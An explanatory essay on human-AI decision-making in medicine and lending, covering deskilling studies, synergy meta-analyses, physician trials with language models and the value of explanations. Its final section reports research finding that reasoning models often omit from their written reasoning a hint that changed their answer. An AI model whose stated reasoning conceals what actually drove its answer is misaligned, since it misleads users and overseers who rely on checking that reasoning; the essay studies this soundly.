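*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant decline in Norway in the share of colonoscopies that detected at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

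| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate was 28.4% before they ever used the software and, The Hospitalist reports, 25.3% with it on. This complicates the Polish result, because randomised trials have found that such software raises detection, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for. The software may also have done little for doctors this experienced, as in Norway, or the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

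The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between the patients. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so they could not rule out that a change in patients or working conditions at about the same time caused the decline. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy used the software. This makes the later patients with and without AI more comparable with each other, but not with the patients examined before the software was introduced.

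The Norwegian study cannot rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' detection rate started at 28%, and the margin of error for their later rate runs from about 23% to about 31%, so the data are consistent with a decline almost as large as the Polish one. The apparent improvement among inexperienced doctors is misleading. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had low detection rates from the start. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the group's rate would still have risen from 31.9% to about 35.8%, because the other four performed a larger share of the colonoscopies.

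The inexperienced doctors may also have lost some skill through using the software and gained as much through practice. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first. Like the Polish researchers, Pedersen and colleagues had no group that worked without the software throughout.

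The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. (Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.) The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under 5 mm, which are among those the software helps most to find, so a doctor who had become worse only at noticing these would have shown no decline.

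A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre from 2021 to 2023. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without the software did not decline after the centre introduced it. This is evidence against a large, general loss of skill among doctors who still use the software. But those doctors may also have improved through practice over the three years, which could have hidden some loss.

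To separate the effect of the software from the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it for several months. They would then compare how the two groups perform when neither uses the software, on similar patients and over the same weeks. A second comparison a few months later would show whether any loss of skill lasts.

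## Whether people and models decide better together

A doctor who sometimes follows a model's wrong advice may still make better decisions with the model than without it. But a hospital that could use the model alone also needs to know whether adding the doctor helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human–AI synergy, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, from "human augmentation", in which they do better than the person alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve. A poor forecaster who copies half of a good model's answers will improve but still do worse than the model.

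### When a pair beats the model

Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases, and a person sees its advice before she makes the final decision. Let *a* be the probability that she gives the right answer when the advice is right, and *b* the probability that she gives the right answer when the advice is wrong. Then

pair's accuracy = 0.85*a* + 0.15*b*.

Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases, and an expert sees its advice before making the final decision. If she follows 90% of the right advice and corrects 40% of the wrong advice, she is right in 82.5% of cases. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 60 of the model's 150 errors but rejects 85 of its 850 right answers, so she gets 25 fewer right than the model alone. If she would have scored 75% on her own, the advice makes her considerably more accurate, but still less accurate than the model.

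A pair beats a model with accuracy *m* when the person corrects more errors than she introduces:

(1 − *m*)*b* > *m*(1 − *a*), or *b* > *m*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 0.85 and *a* at 0.9, *b* must exceed about 0.57 for the pair to beat the model. For synergy, the pair must also beat the person working alone, which is the harder condition if she is more accurate than the model.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it, as with overrides of a formula. If the model is right 95% of the time and a person corrects 40% of its errors, she has to accept about 98% of its correct advice just to match its accuracy. Correcting an error can also take more than spotting it, because a doctor who rightly doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia still has to work out what the patient does have.

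### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. They put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with the AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

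The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Together they did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the pair 69%. People could have matched the AI by accepting all its answers. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. By the formula above, people working with the AI must have answered correctly in at least 63% of the cases where it was wrong, even if they always accepted its correct advice.

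Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but some of the pattern would probably appear even if it weren't. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the AI systems studied, so the pair's results depended largely on what people could already do. When people are better than the AI, any improvement on their own performance counts as synergy, but when the AI is better, they can improve a great deal and still fall short of it. The gain over people alone was large where the AI was better (*g* = 0.74).

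The type of task also mattered. Human-AI pairs lost accuracy when they had to choose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as in most questions about diagnosis or parole. When they produced open-ended work such as text or images, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results and the true effect could easily be zero. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

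The results varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair of person and model. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or online workers. The experiments stop in mid-2023, before most of the research on physicians and language models. As models improve, they will be more accurate than people at more tasks, and on tasks like these, pairs did worse than the AI alone. But presenting advice better could improve how people use it, and researchers have since tested this with physicians.

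### Physicians with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the end of 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

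The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but that estimate is rough because it comes from only three runs. The margin of error for its lead over the physicians without AI is 2 to 30 percentage points.

Some of the physicians may not have received good advice from GPT-4 in the first place. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once before. Poor questions may have led to worse answers. The formula applies only if the person sees the same answers the model would give alone.

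In a later trial of treatment decisions rather than diagnosis, physicians who used a language model did about as well as the model alone. Treatment decisions are harder to mark as right or wrong than diagnoses. NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, by a physician who studies such decisions, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery or radiation could leave either man incontinent, and one might accept that risk while the other might not. A score for treatment decisions therefore depends partly on which choices the graders consider reasonable.

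*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better-designed tool would help and whether the physician or the AI should give an opinion first. The trial used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other group answered first and could then revise.

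| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The top row gives medians and the other rows give averages. The AI's median in the later trial was about 90%. Physicians clearly did better with the new tool than without it. The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two orders.

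The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% in both rows comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. They knew they would get the AI's help, so they may not have tried as hard at first, and a second look might have improved some answers even without the AI. The physicians were also more used to AI than those in the earlier trial, so the tool's design may not be the only reason they gained more.

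The AI's advice sometimes made physicians' answers worse. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The physicians' answers also influenced the AI, although it was told to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first and 3% of the time when the AI had. A physician who answers first may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it is partly repeating what she told it.

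Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. They gave physicians and the AI a complete written summary of each patient, so neither had to gather the facts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, warns that most rely on written cases and do not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports similar results from a broader analysis of 52 clinical studies. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. Even those teams are weak evidence of synergy, because a team that is exactly as good as its better member will sometimes beat both by luck.

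The same article describes a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. A better diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment, and the trials with written cases could not test whether it did.

### The dispute over autonomous AI

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist, and three co-authors argue that physicians may soon make AI's decisions worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They claim that AI already matches or outperforms physicians at gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose skill through relying on it. Once AI alone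 is consistently better than people alone, they argue, it will also be better than people and AI together. They predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) bases its claim about people and AI working together on Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, probably the analysis that Hindustan Times describes. It gives algorithm aversion as one reason why physicians would reject good advice. It also cites chess, where people working with computers were for a time stronger than computers alone, but no longer were by 2017.

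Some comparisons between AI and physicians are less impressive than they look. A Microsoft system made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 trial was closer to ordinary care. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

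There is stronger evidence that physicians often fail to improve AI's decisions than that they would make them worse. In the 106 experiments, pairs of people and AI were on average less accurate than the AI alone where the AI was better than the person. But nearly all the experiments gave people the final say, so they are weak evidence about other arrangements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with AI were not significantly worse than the AI alone. The formula supports part of the essay's argument, because as a model improves, physicians have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly reject. But physicians could still improve on the model if they very rarely rejected right advice and caught enough of the remaining errors.

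The American Medical Association (AMA) had adopted a policy in June that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Its chief executive, John Whyte, answered the essay in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He argued that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called "an art", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published the same week, states that physicians are responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

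These replies do not show that physicians are more accurate at any of the five tasks. Someone could accept all the essay's predictions about diagnosis and still want a physician to explain the diagnosis and discuss what to do. The AMA's point about patients' goals is a stronger objection to autonomous prescribing, because treatment can follow the guidelines and still be wrong for a particular patient, as Dr. Parker believed about PE-TER's recommendation of blood thinners.

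According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the conclusion. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction was about the next four years. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that physicians still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including one on an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder.

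Some evidence comes from real cases rather than invented ones. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1-preview read the triage notes of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. It gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors, a lead of about nine patients over the better doctor. However, the study tested only diagnoses made from written notes, not the care that would have followed.

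Whyte's most important objection may be about patients. He cited a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, which found that most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Without a physician, the patient still has to work with the AI, and usually knows less medicine than the physician would. Better questions from the model might solve the problem. Google's AMIE was better than physicians at drawing out symptoms, but only in simulated consultations.

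Both sides have interests at stake. The AMA speaks for the profession whose work the essay expects AI to take over. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, runs Curai Health, which uses AI to treat patients online, and his co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, takes a position between the two. He expects the best care to come from physicians working with AI, but he agrees that the human sometimes makes the result worse.

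### Advice, averaging and routing

In most of these studies, a model gives advice and a person makes the decision. This lets the person use information that the model lacks and consider what the patient wants. But the two together decide better than either would alone only if the person can tell when the model is wrong, and many people cannot.

Averaging does not require that skill. The person and the model each make an estimate without seeing the other's, and a fixed rule combines the two. Suppose they both predict how many days patients will stay in hospital, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *s* be the typical size of the model's errors, *t* the typical size of the person's errors and *r* the correlation between them. (The typical size here is the standard deviation.) If the two estimates count equally, then

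typical error of the average = ½√(*s*² + *t*² + 2*rst*).

If the model is typically wrong by two days and the doctor by three, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their predictions is typically wrong by about 1.8 days. The average is more accurate than the model alone, even though the doctor is less accurate than the model, because their errors partly cancel out. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 2.2 days, and the hospital would do better to use the model alone.

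Unequal weights can help. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the doctor's estimate is about 14%, which reduces the typical error to just under two days. Her estimate should get some weight as long as *r* is less than *s*/*t*, or 0.67 in this example. Finding the weights requires past cases with known outcomes. Dawes and colleagues similarly suggested adding an expert's judgement to a formula as another input.

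Vaccaro and colleagues point out that synergy could never occur if a pair's performance were simply the average of the two separate performances. But averaging the two judgements can produce an answer more accurate than either. This works less well if either side is given the other's answer first, as the AI was when physicians answered before it. It also requires numerical estimates. If a doctor gives a 40% chance of cancer and a model gives 80%, the average is 60%, which the hospital can compare with its cut-off, but a plain "yes" and a plain "no" have no useful average. And because the answers are combined mechanically, a doctor who notices a decisive fact that the model has missed can shift the result only part of the way.

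Routing means sending each case to either the person or the model. If the hospital sends a share *f* of cases to the doctor and leaves the rest to the model, then

accuracy = *m* + *f* × (doctor's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on those cases).

Suppose a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, but in only 120 of the 200 about which it is least certain. If a doctor takes those 200 and is right in 150, the total rises to 880. If they are hard for her too and she is right in only 110, the total falls to 840. The model's uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to send her a case, and the hospital also needs to know how well she does on similar cases.

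In a 2020 study described by Everett and colleagues, Wilder and co-authors trained a model on data on pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained it to be most accurate where the pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to defer to them. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

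Medicine already uses a simple form of routing. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, a system that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. Because clinicians do not have to approve every dose, they save time and cannot reject a correct dose, but they also cannot catch a wrong one that falls within the limits.

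Advice and averaging both require a person to look at every case, while the doctor in the routing example sees only one in five. But if she never sees the other 800, the hospital cannot tell whether she would have caught some of the model's errors. The hospital could send her a random sample of those cases without the model's answers and compare her accuracy with the model's once the outcomes are known.

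## Whether explanations help people rely on models correctly

Many people cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and researchers have studied explanations more than any other remedy. In theory, seeing why a model gave an answer should help people judge whether to accept it. On average, people given explanations have been only slightly more accurate than people given the same advice without them. In several experiments, accuracy improved because people accepted advice more often, not because they caught more errors.

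### Four explanations of one loan decision

Suppose a bank's opaque model estimates that a loan applicant has a 28% risk of default, compared with 10% for the average applicant. The bank normally refuses anyone above 20%, but a loan officer makes the final decision. The bank could show the officer any of four kinds of explanation for the estimate.

*Feature attribution* assigns each fact about the applicant a share of the prediction. A common method, SHAP, gives the model the facts one at a time and averages the effect of each fact over every possible order. Suppose only two facts matter, the applicant's income and her debts. With neither fact, the model predicts the average risk of 10%. With her income alone it predicts 16%, with her debts alone 14%, and with both 28%. Her income adds 6 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, an average of 10. Her debts add 4 or 12, an average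 of 8. The officer sees "income +10, debts +8", which adds up to the 18 points above average, but the explanation doesn't show that 8 of those points arise only because the applicant has both a low income and high debts. For an image, this kind of explanation is usually a heat map of the most influential areas.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a small change to the application that would have changed the model's prediction. For example, the model might have put the risk below 20% if the applicant had owed $9,000 instead of $15,000. The applicant learns what would change the prediction, but paying down the debt might not make her any more likely to repay the new loan.

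An *example-based* explanation shows earlier applicants whose data resemble hers. Its value depends on how the software picks the examples. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used software that showed similar images with the same label as the prediction. Examples chosen this way can only support the prediction. If the model wrongly called a harmless mole a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the user saw melanomas that looked like it.

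Finally, a language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences, such as "Her income is low compared with her debts, and she changed jobs recently." It may give its reasons after the answer, or write out its reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call *chain-of-thought*. In either case, the facts it mentions may not have affected the prediction.

### Exposing errors, persuading and teaching

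An explanation can expose an error that the officer can check. If it gives the applicant's income as $3,800 but the payslips add up to $38,000, the officer knows this prediction is unsound, whatever she thinks of the model in general.

An explanation can also persuade. A fluent paragraph may make the officer more willing to accept a refusal, whether or not the refusal is right. This can still raise her accuracy if the model is right often enough. Suppose a model is right in a share *m* of yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes people *d* percentage points more likely to accept its advice, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Their accuracy then changes by

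*md* − (1 − *m*)*d* = (2*m* − 1)*d*.

If a model is right 75% of the time and people become 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 5 points. They are no better at telling right advice from wrong, and they reject fewer of the model's errors. If an experiment reports only average accuracy, readers cannot tell whether people's judgement improved or they just accepted more advice.

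Explanations may teach as well. Over several hundred applications, the officer might notice that the model tends to be wrong when its explanation mentions a recent change of job. To learn this, she has to find out how earlier loans turned out, and the benefit appears only in later decisions. (A refused applicant may have her own claim to an explanation, whether or not it helps the officer decide.)

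### How much explanations add to advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people classified cases with or without help from AI. People who received advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no advice (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received advice without explanations (0.01 to 0.16), so almost all the benefit apparently came from the advice itself.

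In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants' scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. With that standard deviation, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about six points over no advice, but by only about one point over advice alone.

Even that one point may be too high. In the experiments Haag judged to have a low risk of bias, explanations improved on plain advice by 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The effect was 0.11 in experiments with some risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. This suggests that weaker methods, such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment had begun, inflated some of the results.

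The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The improvement over plain advice was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. Haag did not examine text written by language models as a separate kind of explanation. The analysis also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it provides little evidence on whether people learn from explanations.

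Some individual studies are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw explanations with the AI's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. More experienced dermatologists gained about as much as the others. But each dermatologist worked under both conditions, and Haag excluded such studies because practice in one phase can affect performance in the next.

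In the used-car experiment, explanations helped people accept right advice, but there was no sign that they helped people reject wrong advice. The 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some also saw a short written explanation, and nobody was told afterwards whether an answer had been right. People accepted right advice in 74.6% of cases with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

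Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, almost entirely because people accepted more correct advice. There was no sign that explanations helped people catch wrong advice, but each person saw only four cases of it, so the experiment could have missed a modest change.

The experiment tested another way of making the advice more transparent. Half the participants saw separate judgements based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, as well as the combined advice. When the two judgements agreed, people who could see them rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who could not. When the judgements disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. Both judgements also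 came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

Participants who had both the separate judgements and the explanations were right 66.9% of the time, more than any other group. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

Two older experiments had already shown that people can fail to correct a model's error even when an explanation reveals it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Some of the AI's predictions were deliberately biased; one version, for example, diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73.0% to 61.7%. When heat maps showed that the model was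 relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants could see how the formula weighted each fact about an apartment, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights understood the formula better but were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* attributes the worse corrections to people focusing on how the formula worked instead of on the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had too much information to take in. An inaccurate explanation could not have caused the problem, because participants saw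 the formula itself.

### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform the model because they rarely let people check the model's answer. Suppose a model's answer is that 8,051 is not a prime number. Most people would need some time to confirm this on their own, but if the explanation is that 83 × 97 = 8,051, they can confirm it in a minute. They don't need to know anything about the model, and if the factors were wrong, multiplying them would give a different number.

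The loan officer has no such test. If she reads that the applicant's low income added ten points to the risk, she can confirm the income from a payslip. But to check the ten points, she would have to work out how strongly income predicts default among similar applicants, which is most of the original task. If checking takes as long as deciding for herself, the advice saves her time only when she accepts it unchecked.

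Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People saw an AI's prediction of which exit a maze led to, and some also saw an explanation. On hard mazes, where a good explanation saved a lot of effort, people with explanations accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. This is one of the clearer cases of explanations helping people catch errors, but few professional decisions have an answer that can be checked as directly as a route through a maze.

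The effort of checking also helps to explain why many people hardly look at explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 online participants to predict which students would drop out of university. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on this last step. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow it. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because it was odd, but the short times suggest that many never read it.

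People spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed, after adjustment for other factors. The explanation with the hidden instruction came with an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone. Ignoring explanations in such cases is reasonable if the person and the AI are usually both right. But when both make the same mistake, the explanation may be the only warning, and people are least likely to read it because the AI agrees with them.

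Even an easy check is useful only if it gives different results for right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but unusual-looking mole that a model labelled melanoma. The written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which anyone could see in the photograph. But unusual harmless moles are often lopsided too, so a reader without medical training would confirm the statement and become more confident in a wrong answer.

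### Explanations written by language models

Fluent text could make it easier to check the AI's answers by telling people where to look, but it could also be more persuasive than a heat map. Xu and colleagues compared these effects in 623 people without medical training, who judged whether moles were melanomas. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

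| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly persuaded people to agree with the AI. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right in five cases out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

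People also seemed unable to judge the quality of the written explanations. Dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among those the dermatologists rated poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

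The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong. They did best with the prediction alone, and written explanations helped them least. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes the physicians' resilience to clinical experience, which lets them test an explanation against what they already know.

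Experience probably helped, because 320 medical students who did the same task were more likely to follow wrong advice. But the contrast between physicians and lay people is exaggerated by their different accuracy without AI. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, while the lay people were right in about 70%, so wrong advice could change far fewer of the physicians' answers from right to wrong.

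The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the advice. Half the participants in each group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the other half saw it first. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and lay people did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when a written explanation came first. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference between the two orders in their trial, but they compared average scores, which can hide worse performance when the AI is wrong.

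Written reasoning appeared to help radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

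Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice do not support this well. The table gives ranges because how often radiologists followed a diagnosis depended on whether its explanation was correct.

| Form of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
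|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short answer. They did better partly because they followed more of the right diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 gave more right diagnoses when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant. In a different analysis, which adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors, the reasoning still had an advantage. With only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, neither analysis can establish whether seeing the reasoning itself helped.

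Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses usually followed GPT-4's first choice, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 made its errors on different cases in each format, so the errors in the lists may have been harder to spot.

Written explanations can expose errors when the reader has the evidence to check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked with AI partners. On one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI partner described the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could see that the answer was element 7, nitrogen. The team had already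 answered nitrogen and didn't change its answer.

In the tournament as a whole, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because players could compare a cited clue with the question. But superficial features, such as quotations, also swayed players. The features that best predicted a right answer included whether the AI's reasoning was coherent and whether it had understood the question.

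### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be worth checking even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, we can confirm the answer by multiplying them, however the model found them. But reasons for refusing a loan do not prove that the applicant would default. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation cites her income and debts, which made little difference. The loan officer checks the income and debts, finds them accurate and confirms the refusal without considering the postcode.

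*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's faithfulness as separate from whether people find it plausible and whether it helps them. In the skin-disease study, for example, one model classified the images and GPT-4V wrote the explanations. GPT-4V started from the classifier's answer and described features that supported it, without direct access to how the classifier had reached that answer.

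Step-by-step reasoning might seem more trustworthy because the model writes it before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The measure is roughly

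faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer,

with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

The results show that written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where nobody plants a hint and the real influences are unknown. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, and part of Sun's thesis is about how to test whether the existing measures for step-by-step reasoning are reliable.

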